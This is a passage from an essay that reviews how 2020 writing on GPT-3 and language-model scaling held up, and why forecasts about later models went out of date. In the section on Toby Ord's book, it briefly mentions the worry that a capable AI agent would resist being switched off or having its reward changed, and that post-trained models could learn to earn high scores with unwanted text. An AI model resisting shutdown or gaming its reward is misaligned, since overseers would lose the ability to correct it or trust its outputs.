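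Lewis and Mitchell published a larger study that November, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), so the April reply does not address it. They tested people and several GPT models on the original puzzles, on scrambled alphabets, and on alphabets made of symbols. The puzzles required from zero to three generalisations, such as going from single letters to pairs. To address the problem of losing count, they added separate checks of whether a model had grasped the basics of the task with a fictional alphabet. They again found failures on the altered alphabets.

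Some of the comparisons in that study rest on few trials. For symbol alphabets, each result without a generalisation comes from 40 answers, so a score near 50 percent could be off by about 15 points in either direction. With one generalisation, there are 420 answers and the margin is about 5 points. The larger set omits GPT-3, which was unavailable for those experiments, probably because OpenAI had withdrawn its older models in January 2024.

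The 2023 result still describes what GPT-3 could do with an ordinary alphabet, and it is strong for a model that had no solved examples to copy. The variants count against the broader claim that GPT-3 had a general ability to make such analogies, because a small change that leaves the puzzle fair for people made it fail. It is harder to tell whether the models that pass have acquired that ability or are only familiar with a wider range of sequences, because any altered alphabets that researchers publish may be in the next model's training data.

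## Essays of 2020 on scale and understanding

Other writers in 2020 were less interested in single prompts than in whether ever larger text predictors would keep gaining abilities, and whether such a program could understand anything. Those who expected more from scale were mostly right about the models but misjudged the companies. Whether a program can understand depends partly on what "understand" means, which no test score can settle. But some of the arguments about understanding also implied that a text predictor could never do certain things, one of which GPT-3 could already do.

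### A disappointing paper

The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *GPT-3*, called OpenAI's GPT-3 paper disappointing within days of its release. He was an enthusiastic user of GPT-2 and had built a Tumblr bot on it, but he wrote that GPT-3 was "just a bigger GPT-2". The paper listed earlier models by size, from 213 million parameters for the first transformer to 17 billion for the most recent, and he saw GPT-3's 175 billion as the next step in that series. GPT-2 had taught people what a much larger transformer could do, and he thought everyone knew this by 2020.

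The test scores did not impress him either. GPT-2's scores had interested him because the model could do the tests at all without preparation, but OpenAI now seemed to want high scores for their own sake. On SuperGLUE, one solved example in the prompt helped GPT-3 and further examples added little, so the evidence that it learned from the prompt seemed weak to him. He had at first overlooked a second chart, which showed that larger models gained more from examples. He found it more impressive, but it didn't change his mind.

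His best argument concerns arithmetic. OpenAI put 50 solved sums in the prompt before each new one. If GPT-3 had learned ordinary addition from its training text, it needed at most a hint that it should add, and further examples would add nothing. If it could work out any system of rules from examples, 50 might help, but he doubted that a language model had that general ability. Brown and colleagues' scores mostly support him. GPT-3 got 76.9 percent of two-digit additions right with no examples, 99.6 percent with one and 100 percent with 50. On three-digit additions the figures were 34.2, 65.5 and 80.4 percent, so the later examples did help there.

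He thought OpenAI had neglected its most remarkable result, GPT-3's ability to use made-up words. When the prompt defined "farduddle" as jumping up and down really fast, GPT-3 wrote a sentence about a little sister who started doing "crazy farduddles". Linguists give children similar tasks, and earlier language models had done poorly on them. By his account, OpenAI tried six made-up words, reported six successes and moved on, although it measured some 40 other tasks in detail.

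In a later comment on his own post, nostalgebraist wrote that the post held up well, but he withdrew several points. He no longer cared whether the model deserved the name GPT-3. He said it was "just wrong" to call the paper nearly the least interesting one imaginable on transformers, because it is useful to know what happens after such a large increase in size, even if nothing new happens. He still believed that large transformers are fundamentally like small ones, but admitted that he had treated a disputed claim as settled. He had also assumed that nobody would use few-shot prompting in practice, so the release of the API surprised him.

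He kept two criticisms, and both are fair. Describing few-shot prompting as a kind of learning had caused a lot of confusion, and the paper spent most of its effort matching older systems when GPT-3 could probably do things that no earlier system could. A reader pointed out that the post is more about the paper than the model, and it reads that way now. It reviews the experiments well but is a poor guide to what larger models would do.

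### Gwern's argument from the last bits

Gwern also thought the benchmarks missed what was new about GPT-3, but he drew the opposite conclusion. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, he wrote that nobody could have guessed from its scores on LAMBADA or WinoGrande how inventive its writing would be. He blamed the tests and urged people to read samples.

According to his strong scaling hypothesis, once researchers have a network design that works at any size, they can train ever larger versions on more data, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to predict everything in the data. He used addition to illustrate how this could happen. A network can store thousands of sums more easily than it can learn to add, so it begins by memorising. But the web contains far too many sums to store, and eventually a general method for adding takes less room than the list.

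To show how far prediction might go, he described what a model has to learn at each level of error, measured in bits per character. A guess between two equally likely options has an error of one bit.

| Bits per character | What the model has learned |
|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing |
| About 5 | How often each letter and space occurs |
| 3 to 4 | Spelling, common words and punctuation |
| Just under 3 | Which words tend to appear together |
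| About 2 | Sentences that begin to make sense |
| 1 to 2 | A few sentences at a time that sound human |
| About 0.7 | What people achieve when they predict text themselves |

The later improvements in prediction look tiny when measured in bits per character. In the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream", a model that hasn't learned how names relate to pronouns would give "he" and "she" equal odds, which adds one bit to its error. Averaged over the sentence's 73 characters, that is less than 0.02 bits per character, though any reader would notice the wrong pronoun. Keeping track of who is alive in a story, or what a character secretly wants, reduces the average error even less. Gwern concluded that a model gains most of what people call intelligence in the last few tenths of a bit, and that a model which predicts text as well as a person must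 have acquired it.

The argument makes it plausible that perfect prediction requires understanding, but it gives no reason to think that training will achieve perfect prediction, as *The Scaling Hypothesis* acknowledges. Gwern had long felt that the argument was too much like a magic trick. He thought there might not be enough text in the world, or the necessary network might be impossibly large, or the network might keep collecting facts without learning to reason. GPT-3 persuaded him because its loss kept falling as the scaling laws predicted, and because it could follow examples in a prompt, which nobody had designed it to do.

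He overstates the drop in loss from GPT-2 to GPT-3. He writes that the loss halved, from about 3.3 to 1.73, but the first number is in bits and the second is in the natural units that OpenAI's formulas use. In natural units GPT-2's loss was about 2.30, so the drop was about 25 percent. If anything, this helps his case, since the same gain in ability came with a smaller drop in loss. He also calculated that 1,000 times more compute would lower the loss to 1.24, a further 28 percent. That drop would have been about as large as the previous one, though he expected it to be smaller.

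He asked what a model with that loss would be able to do and answered "I don't know", and he knew of nobody else who did. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, object that experiments could refute the claim that errors fall as a power of compute, but not the claim that new abilities emerge unexpectedly as errors fall. The second claim doesn't specify which abilities will emerge or when. They are right that it gives a forecaster little to work with, but it did rule something out. If GPT-4 had used 64 times as much compute as GPT-3 and had done no better on exams, few people would still defend the claim.

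Gwern was right that abilities would keep appearing as models grew, but increasing model size helped little on the MATH contest problems until researchers added mathematical text to the training data and took the most common answer from many attempts.

### Gwern's forecasts about companies

*The Scaling Hypothesis* was much less accurate about who would build the next models. Gwern thought GPT-3 was unlikely to start an arms race. He described Google Brain as too practical for such expensive speculation. He said DeepMind wanted to reproduce the brain piece by piece and expected to need another decade or two. He wrote that competitors had the money and the chips but lacked "the courage of their convictions". On 26 October 2020 he noted that no other model had passed 17 billion parameters.

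Within two years of the GPT-3 paper, several other developers, including Google and DeepMind, had trained larger models. In May 2022 Gwern wrote a sequel, *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, which acknowledges this and makes predictions for the next two years. An outside evaluation of the predictions followed on 4 October 2024, and he has since added his own verdicts in brackets. The table lists five of the predictions.

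| Prediction, May 2022 | Gwern's later verdict |
|---|---|
| Large companies will be too afraid of bad publicity to give users direct access to their models | His "most important wrong prediction" |
| Somebody will build a music generator | Right: Suno and Udio did |
| Deep learning will take over the analysis of tables of data | Largely right |
| The largest image models will resist deliberately misleading pictures without special research | Not yet proven; researchers dropped the question |
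| A successor to Gato, DeepMind's general-purpose agent, may or may not show remarkable generalisation | Unknown; Google moved DeepMind to a rival for ChatGPT |

The fifth prediction could hardly have been wrong. Gwern also expected that after the Chinchilla paper, nobody would publish a model that was bigger than PaLM and used all its parameters for every token. Outsiders can't fully check this, because companies stopped disclosing model sizes soon afterwards. He also suggested that mathematics might be about to advance suddenly, including on olympiad problems. That was a good guess, given how unlikely forecasters that year thought an olympiad gold medal was.

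He excuses his mistake about large companies by saying that nobody, inside or outside OpenAI, foresaw how popular ChatGPT would be. OpenAI's modest launch supports that claim. But he had made the same kind of mistake before. In 2020 he thought companies would not build large models, and in 2022 he thought they would not let people use them. Both times he underestimated how quickly companies would copy a competitor's success.

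### The octopus on the cable

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) made the best-known argument that such models cannot understand language at all. They wrote the paper before GPT-3, partly in reaction to loose claims that models "understand" text. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, a blog reply, the dispute goes back to a long Twitter discussion in 2018, and the paper won a prize at ACL 2020, the field's main conference.

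The argument depends on its definitions. A language model, in *Climbing towards NLU*, is any system trained only to predict strings of text. Form is the text itself, the marks or sounds. Meaning is the relation between a form and what a speaker wants to get across with it:

M ⊆ E × I

Here *E* is the set of expressions and *I* the set of communicative intents, which usually concern something outside language. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it. A system trained only on *E* has no examples of the pairs in *M*, so Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot learn them.

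"Climbing towards NLU" illustrates its argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. O is extremely good at finding statistical patterns, but it knows no English and has never seen the islands. After listening for a long time, it can predict B's replies well. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

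How long O can pass as B depends on what A wants. Small talk is easy, because O has seen plenty of it. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one, and asks how well it works. O can't build it, since it doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to. But B often praised A's ideas after similar messages, so O sends praise. A may well be satisfied. Bender and Koller argue that this is because A supplies the meaning herself, as people are so used to finding an intention behind words that they do so even when there is none.

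Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. To answer, O has to connect the words with real objects and invent something useful, and it fails.

In a second example, Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on all the Java code on GitHub, without a compiler or any record of what the programs output. They argue that nobody should expect it to run a program correctly, because the data does not include what the code does. They allow that a model could conceivably learn this if it also saw tests with inputs and expected outputs, which they count as more than form.

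Bender and Koller also tried two prompts on GPT-2 and printed the results in appendices. One was A's call for help against the bear, and GPT-2's continuations would not have helped her. The other was "Three plus five equals", which GPT-2 failed to complete reliably. They wrote that GPT-2 could not do this sum and argued that no pure language model could.

### What later models could test

Bender and Koller's remark about sums was out of date before the conference opened in July 2020, because GPT-3, a pure language model by their definition, could already add two-digit numbers.

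The bear is a less useful test. Today's assistants give sensible advice about bears, but Bender and Koller could reply that these systems are no longer trained on form alone, because they were post-trained on human judgements and many also learn from images. A model trained on the web may also have read the answer, since many pages are about bear attacks, whereas O had heard only two people talk. The Java case has a similar problem, because web pages often show a program next to its output.

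None of this refutes the claim about meaning. If meaning requires a link to intentions and things outside the text, a model that learned addition from text has learned a very useful pattern but not meaning. Someone who accepts that definition can also accept every score in the *GPT-4 Technical Report*.

But Bender and Koller went further when they considered whether O could manage with far more text. They answered that people keep finding new things to say, so without meaning O would have to memorise an endless list of messages and replies. This claim about behaviour has held up poorly. GPT-4 gives sensible replies to many requests that nobody has made before, so it can't have memorised those replies. Either training on text can supply something that functions much like meaning, or a system can talk sensibly about new situations without it. The first possibility is hard to reconcile with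 their principle, while the second is compatible with it but makes it matter much less to anyone who wants to predict what a model can do.

Some replies argue that there is more to learn from form. People write down true statements, and these carry information about what the words stand for. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) analyzes this idea for simple formal languages. It assumes that a system can find out from text whether two expressions are equal, as it could from a line in a program asserting that two values match. If every expression has the same value wherever it appears, the system can learn to reproduce all the relations between meanings. But if values change with context, as those of "I" and "here" do, this can become impossible for any program. The first finding supports the replies, while the second supports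 the view they dispute, since ordinary language is full of words whose values change with context.

Others reject the definition. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that a concept's meaning comes largely from its role among other concepts. A person can know what "justice" means without being able to point at it, and can talk sensibly about an animal they have never seen. On this view, a language model can have much of a concept's meaning, because text is full of information about those roles, though it may still lack another part, such as the ability to recognise a coconut.

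Bender has not changed her position. In 2021 she and three co-authors popularised the phrase "stochastic parrots" for language models that string words together without reference to meaning. In 2023 she offered a new version of the octopus thought experiment, in which a reader who knows no Thai is locked in a Thai library without pictures or dictionaries. Her University of Washington course slides set out Bender and Koller's argument in the same file as a student's question about ChatGPT. Her position is consistent, because better performance could not count against the paper's definition of meaning, though this is a weaker defence of what the paper said about sums.

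### Marcus and Davis on the whole approach

Marcus and Davis tested GPT-3 and concluded in *GPT-3, Bloviator* that more data gives a more fluent approximation to language but "does not make for trustworthy intelligence". GPT-3 failed at biological, physical, psychological and social reasoning, as GPT-2 had, and they saw no reason to expect the approach to fix this. They described GPT-3's method as a huge act of cutting and pasting. They thought it learned how words go together without inferring anything about the world, even something as basic as the fact that grape juice is a drink.

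They write that a hundred times more input data had helped only a bit, which overstates the increase in data from GPT-2 to GPT-3. The number of parameters grew about 117-fold, but the training text grew only about 14-fold. GPT-3 was therefore a weaker test of "more data" than they supposed, and much of the later improvement came from adding text.

The claim that GPT-3 worked by cutting and pasting text was doubtful even in 2020. GPT-3 solved most three-digit additions, although hardly any of them appeared in its training text. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, who made the claim, also tested GPT-3 on a prompt about Jack and his top from a 1972 doctoral thesis, and wrote that it was still out of reach for language software. GPT-4 completed the prompt correctly less than three years later.

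Marcus and Davis's warning that "you can never really trust what it says" has held up much better, since InstructGPT and ChatGPT still made up facts. They had linked this unreliability to a lack of understanding and expected both to persist. But models became much better at the reasoning problems while still inventing facts, though less often. The article was therefore useful advice on whether to check GPT-3's answers, but a poor forecast of how later models would develop.

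### A middle position

In *Welcome to the Next Level of Bullshit* (Nautilus, 2020), the philosopher Raphaël Millière wrote that whether GPT-3 understands what it says depends on how much one takes understanding to require. GPT-3 has only the contexts in which the word "dog" occurs, whereas a child learns the word by meeting dogs. He thought this explained GPT-3's trouble with questions about how familiar objects look. GPT-3 also has no purpose in speaking, but he allowed that it might have acquired "its own form of semantic competence".

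The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished liars, who care about the truth enough to hide it, from bullshitters, who don't care whether what they say is true. Millière called GPT-3 a bullshit engine in this sense because it predicts text without regard to its truth. This was a fair description of the base model, and it explains why fluent errors are so hard to spot. Post-training later gave developers a way to reward truth, at least as far as the raters could recognise it, and InstructGPT was more truthful than GPT-3 as a result. The description also understates what base models could do. The base GPT-4's confidence closely matched its accuracy on exam questions, so it contained good information about which answers were likely to be true, whether or not it used that information when writing.

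Millière's practical predictions have aged best. He used a service based on GPT-3 to produce a philosophy essay, with some selection over several tries, and colleagues thought it could pass as the work of a first-year student. He wrote that language models might soon be to essays what calculators are to arithmetic, and that it wasn't obvious how to set homework that would prevent cheating. He expected similar models to become widely available whatever OpenAI decided, and people arguing online to begin accusing each other of being machines. Nautilus published these predictions in September 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT made essay cheating a common complaint. He didn't have to decide whether GPT-3 understood anything, or how good the next model would be, because GPT-3 was already nearly good enough and he only had to imagine more people having access to it.

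### A book about game players

GPT-3 also made some earlier writing outdated. The philosopher Toby Ord published *The Precipice*, a book about risks to humanity's survival, in March 2020, two months before the GPT-3 paper. Its chapter on AI based its picture of progress on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a reward. This was reasonable, because the most impressive systems of the late 2010s had learned to play games that way. Ord worried that designers would fail to write a reward that captured what people value, and that a capable agent would resist attempts to switch it off or change its reward.

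In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), Ord returned to his book *The Precipice* because people kept asking him how the risks had changed. For AI, a large part of the answer is that language models had replaced game-playing systems at the front of the field. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he described how narrow the older systems were. DeepMind was excited that AlphaZero could play three games (chess, shogi and Go), but the system couldn't play card games, which involve chance and hidden information, or do anything that wasn't a game. Language models brought what he called a "spectacular improvement in generality".

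Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* argues that a program that learns to predict text has to practise on nearly everything, because almost any intellectual problem can be put into text, as Alan Turing had noticed 60 years before. A game-playing program practises on only one game, and its designers have to find a new reward for each further task.

The shift weakens one part of the old worry, that designers would have to write down human values from scratch, because the training text is full of people explaining what they want. But post-training reintroduced a reward, and with it the risk that a model would learn to earn high scores with text that nobody wanted. Since 2024 developers have also relied heavily on reinforcement learning to train models on problems with checkable answers. In this respect the newest models resemble the agents in *The Precipice* more than GPT-4 did, although they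 learn to predict human text first.

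## Why the commentary went out of date

A writer in 2020 could describe GPT-3 accurately and still give readers a poor idea of the models they would be using three years later. At least six things may have helped make the commentary out of date, from the way critics worded their conclusions to the time it takes to publish a study. They overlap, so it is hard to say how much each one mattered. Each should have left some evidence, but some of the evidence conflicts with each explanation.

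### One model's failure as a limit of the method

In 2020 it was easy to go from "GPT-3 gets this wrong" to "language models can't do this", because GPT-3 was the largest and best-known model and there was little to compare it with. The second claim is a forecast about all language models, including those that nobody has built yet.

Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, found the same habit among language researchers. He uses "underclaiming" to mean making current systems look less capable than they are. One of his examples starts with a 2017 experiment in which Jia and Liang used a simple program to alter items from SQuAD, a reading test. The altered items fooled the best systems but not people. The table gives F1 scores for the best system Jia and Liang tested and for two later ones.

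| System | Year | Original SQuAD | First altered version | Second altered version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoNet | 2017 | 81 | 39 | 50 |
| BERT-Base | 2018 | 87 | 64 | 72 |
| XLNet-Base | 2019 | 89 | 69 | 77 |

Within two years, the gap to a perfect score had halved on both altered versions. Yet an award-winning 2020 paper cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems", and Bowman found similar statements in other widely cited papers.

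He also warns about tests that consist only of questions some model got wrong. Any model that makes mistakes will score zero on a collection of its own mistakes, and a similar model will do badly too. People often disagree about the right answer to a language question, so even a careful person would score zero on a test made up only of questions where they gave the minority answer. Marcus and Davis did something milder when they dropped every prompt that AI Dungeon continued sensibly.

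Bowman therefore proposes that anyone who reports a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best one available, and whether somebody designed the test to trick that model or one like it. He limits the rule to failures because researchers usually repeat a success on the next generation of models but seldom go back to a failure. People can therefore keep citing an old failure for years without a newer result to compare it with.

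However, some of GPT-3's failures reflected a limit of the method. Making GPT-3 larger did little to help it follow instructions, and even the largest PaLM solved under 9 percent of the MATH problems before Google trained it on mathematical text. Critics who wrote in 2020 that predicting ordinary web text would not be enough for these tasks had a good case, but any who assumed that developers would try nothing else were mistaken.

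### Base models and plain requests

GPT-3 continued text, but many people judged it by whether it did what they asked. When it continued an instruction with more instructions, it was natural to conclude that it hadn't understood. The best evidence that this misled people is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 with a little extra training, which contractors strongly preferred to the original. Well-chosen examples in GPT-3's prompt removed about half of that advantage.

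Post-training explains less of the improvement in knowledge and reasoning. OpenAI credits GPT-4's exam results mainly to its original training. GPT-3 did badly on MMLU even with solved examples in its prompt, so a confusing format was not the main reason for its low score. Text-davinci-002 did little better than GPT-3 on Marcus and Davis's stories, despite its post-training. Judging a base model by its response to plain requests was likely to underrate its usefulness, but GPT-3 also knew much less than GPT-4 and could do much less.

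### Low starting scores

People estimating an unfamiliar quantity often start from a number they have and adjust it too little, which psychologists call anchoring. The Hypermind forecasters had a very low record score to start from on MATH and a higher one on MMLU, and they missed by more than three times as much on MATH as on MMLU. Anchoring would produce both results, but two tests are weak evidence.

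Carbon capture doesn't fit the explanation that low starting figures always hold forecasts down. The amount captured was also tiny at first, but forecasters in the 2022 tournament expected far more than the machines went on to capture.

Predicting a value close to the current one is also sensible most of the time. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that individual forecasters in that tournament did not beat a rule that predicts no change. The rule works badly for a new test that few groups have worked on, because a single project can multiply the best score. The low score on MATH in 2021 gave forecasters no reason to think it was such a test.

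### Several improvements at once

Suppose that over three years, larger budgets improve models tenfold, better training methods fivefold, and better prompting and post-training threefold. Each figure stands for the amount of extra compute that would have had the same effect. If the three are independent, the total is

10 × 5 × 3 = 150

A writer who tracks only the largest improvement expects a tenfold gain. A writer who knows about all three but guesses half the true size of each expects a gain of 5 × 2.5 × 1.5, or about 19 times, an eighth of the true total. These numbers are an illustration, not an estimate of what happened between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

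Minerva raised the record on MATH in roughly this way, by combining a larger model, training on mathematical text, and voting over many answers. Forecasters who considered such sources of improvement separately, as Steinhardt did in his forecasts for 2023, seem to have done better.

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) shows how handicaps in a test can compound to make a good model look poor. Nine independent handicaps that each reduce performance by 10 percent, for example, leave just 39 percent of the original performance. The paper starts with a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that solved 80.8 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, and applies nine downgrades, such as a weaker model, less reasoning, no tools and simpler supporting software, which bring the score down to 9.9 percent. That final figure is only indicative, because the paper had direct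 measurements for only three of the nine steps, and each of those also involved a change of model version.

Improvements are rarely independent, however, so multiplying their gains can exaggerate the total. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments with a small transformer, the product of the separate gains was almost three times the gain from all the changes together.

Loss also changes much less than compute. By Kaplan's formula, 10 times the compute lowers the loss by 11 percent, and 150 times lowers it by 22 percent. The writer who expected 10 times was wrong by a factor of 15 about compute but only by a factor of two about the fall in loss. The error about loss matters most on tasks where a small reduction takes a model from usually failing to usually succeeding.

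### Limited access

Until November 2021, most people who wrote about GPT-3 could not test it themselves and relied on transcripts that others had chosen. Public opinion changed once anyone could try ChatGPT, even though it scored about the same on tests as a model already in the API. This suggests that access mattered a great deal.

People with access were not always much better at predicting what would come next. Tamkin and colleagues recorded what researchers said at the October 2020 meeting on GPT-3. Several expected the gains from scale to continue well beyond GPT-3, and one said the trend felt "like a law of physics or thermodynamics". But the research questions from the meeting included whether scale would bring common sense, causal reasoning or the ability to manipulate symbols. The researchers had a good idea of the direction of progress, but not of which skills would improve first.

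Using a model helps people describe it correctly. To forecast its successor, they also need to know what developers will try next and how well it will work, which they can't learn from using the current model.

### What researchers believed in 2022

By the spring of 2022, about six months after the waitlist ended, most researchers still doubted that scale would be enough. In May and June, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues asked people in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle language, whether they agreed with a series of statements. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) reports the answers of 327 researchers, each with at least two recent papers at the field's main conferences.

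One statement was that existing techniques, scaled up with the compute and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in language processing. Only 17 percent of respondents agreed, but on average they guessed that 47 percent of their colleagues would. This was the largest gap for any statement. They underestimated support for linguistic theory. Half thought that explicit representations of grammar or meaning would be necessary for some important problems.

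This may help explain the tone of some sceptical writing. A researcher who thinks nearly half the field expects scale to solve everything has a reason to stress the models' failures, even if most colleagues already share those doubts. This is a guess, because the survey did not look at what respondents wrote.

GPT-4 did not prove the other 83 percent wrong, because they rejected a very strong claim about "any important real-world problem", and GPT-4 needed post-training as well as scale. In the same survey, 57 percent agreed that recent large models were significant steps towards artificial general intelligence, which means many people who doubted that scale was enough still took the progress seriously.

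The 327 respondents were also only about 5 percent of the researchers who qualified for the survey. Americans made up 58 percent of them, compared with 35 percent of the members of the field's main professional association. More than a third had heard about the survey on Twitter, which may also have led them to overestimate how popular scaling was.

### The age of the models in published tests

By the time a study appears, the model it tested may be several generations old. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers analyzing how pretrained models behave from a 2021 language conference. None had tested a model newer than the summer of 2019, and five had tested only BERT, from 2018. The median gap between a model's release and the paper about it was nearly three years. At another conference late that year, the median gap was two years.

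That is long enough to change a conclusion. On one small test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while a later model called DeBERTa scored 96 percent. The two are so similar in design that researchers could generally have run their BERT analyses on DeBERTa without changing them. Readers of such a literature see the latest successes next to failures from three years earlier, and may conclude that the successes aren't real.

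The delay has grown in medicine since then. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) examined 11,628 records from January 2023 to June 2026. Among those that named a model, the average time between the release of the newest model named and publication rose from about 4 months to about 18.

Gringras and Salahshoor looked at 18,574 papers from several fields and compared the models they tested by capability instead of age, using Epoch AI's index. The best model in the median paper was 10.45 points below the best one available at the time of the test. That is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year. However, most papers don't include test dates, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed a date 180 days before publication. For the 746 papers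 with a usable date, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The typical paper seems to use a model behind the frontier, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

They also estimate that 52.5 percent of the abstracts draw conclusions about AI or language models in general, rather than about the models tested, and this has become more common. An old result does little harm if the sentence reporting it names the model and gives the date, but a general claim such as "language models fail at diagnosis" will mislead readers for as long as people cite it.

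Gringras and Salahshoor tested whether old models made papers more pessimistic by checking whether papers with negative conclusions used older or weaker models than papers with positive ones. They found no clear difference. The estimated gap was 0.29 points smaller for negative papers, which could easily be chance. So the use of old models makes the research literature out of date, but it doesn't obviously explain why some authors are sceptics.

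The delay may be due more to researchers' choice of model than to slow publication. In the medical studies, the median randomised trial used a model 21 months old, while the median preprint, a paper posted before peer review, used one 3 months old. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute this gap to the choice of model, because 62 percent of the trials had used a discontinued family of models, compared with 16 percent of the preprints. Among studies of model families still being updated, trials were no further behind than other research.

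Slow research could explain more of the delay than they suggest. A team that chose the original ChatGPT in early 2023 and published in 2026 would count as having studied a discontinued family, even though the model was current when the team chose it. Their measure also seems to date each family from its latest release, so an update can make a study look more current than it was. And only 22 trials involved a family that was still getting updates.

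Choice clearly matters in some cases. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, examined 40 studies from the year to July 2026, selected for variety rather than at random. The newest model tested was typically 395 days old in journal articles and 56 days old in preprints. But three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026 tested no model less than about 455 days old, and peer review can't have caused that delay. Only three of the 40 studies clearly reran any of their tests on a newer model before they came out.

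Nostalgebraist, Marcus and Davis all published their informal criticism in 2020, within about three months of the GPT-3 paper. They described a current model, and their essays went out of date because better models followed. Publication delay better explains why Bender and Koller's remark about sums was out of date.

### Claims that lasted

Iacono suggests sorting claims by how quickly a new model could overturn them. He expects claims about what AI can and cannot do to go out of date fastest. Patterns of error may or may not persist, and findings about how people and institutions use AI should generally last longer. He hasn't tested this scheme, but the commentary on GPT-3 fits it fairly well.

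| Claim from 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A pure language model can't add small numbers | Already false when the conference paper appeared |
| The prompt about Jack and his top is out of reach | GPT-4 completed it correctly in 2023 |
| You can never really trust what GPT-3 says | Still good advice for GPT-4, which made fewer mistakes |
| Language models will make it hard to set homework | A common complaint after ChatGPT |

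OpenAI's own report on GPT-4 supported the warning about trust. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4 had the same kinds of limitation as earlier GPT models and "still is not fully reliable" because it invents facts and makes reasoning errors. GPT-4's skills were also uneven. It reached about the 99th percentile on the verbal part of the GRE, the American graduate school test, but only the 54th on the writing part.

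The evidence that these problems continued into 2026 is less direct. Iacono cites OpenAI's finding that, with web search, GPT-5 made about 45 percent fewer factual errors than GPT-4o on questions resembling ordinary use. OpenAI sells both models, but if its figure is right, more than half of the errors remained. In the medical papers up to June 2026, invented facts and retrieval, which gives a model documents to draw on, came up together almost four times as often as expected by chance. Researchers evidently still thought the problem needed a remedy, but this doesn't show how often current models make things up. On uneven skill, *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* found in 2026 that larger models still did worse than smaller ones on some benchmark problems.

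Claims that language models are unreliable, however, are harder to refute than claims that they can't do something, which a single success disproves. "Language models invent facts" stays true as long as they ever do it, whether a model is wrong in half its answers or in one in a million. The rate at which a model invents facts is much more useful to know, but it goes out of date about as fast as any other score. InstructGPT, for example, roughly halved GPT-3's rate.

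An outdated claim can also make readers doubt claims that still hold. Bowman warns that people who see a system work well for their own purposes will stop listening to researchers who told them it understands nothing, even when those researchers are right that the system does harm. *GPT-3, Bloviator* had this problem because it based its warning about trust on failures that GPT-4 no longer showed.

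### Enthusiasm and selective memory

Sceptics and enthusiasts both made claims that aged badly. Bowman stresses that hype remained a serious problem, and cites a prominent 2018 paper that claimed machine translation had reached human parity, which several later studies showed was an overstatement. One commenter expected a trillion-parameter rival by the end of 2020, but it did not appear that year. GPT-4's bar exam score, reported as 90th percentile, ranked lower in a fairer comparison.

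Some enthusiastic remarks have not gone out of date, because nobody could test them. One participant in the October 2020 meeting called GPT-3 the first system for which it was "not a dumb thing to ask whether it's AGI", without claiming an answer either way.

People also remember some old claims better than others. A confident statement that a machine will never do something makes a better quotation, once the machine does it, than "this will probably improve, but check the output." Suppose, for example, that 100 people write about a new model, and 20 of them turn out to be badly wrong. If later writers quote each bad essay five times and each sound one once, 56 percent of the quotations will come from the bad ones. Anyone who judges the period by those quotations will think that most of the commentary was foolish.

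Forecasting tournaments are a check on this because the organisers score every question that resolves, not just the memorable ones. Tournament forecasters did underestimate AI test scores, but they also overestimated computing power and carbon capture.

The sound judgements of 2020 are easy to overlook because they now seem obvious. Participants in the October meeting largely agreed that models trained on images as well as text would become more common. Their suggestions for reducing harmful bias included reinforcement learning with human feedback and careful prompting. Some thought a leading developer might have only six to nine months before others could reproduce its results, while Gwern was writing that OpenAI's rivals lacked the conviction to try.
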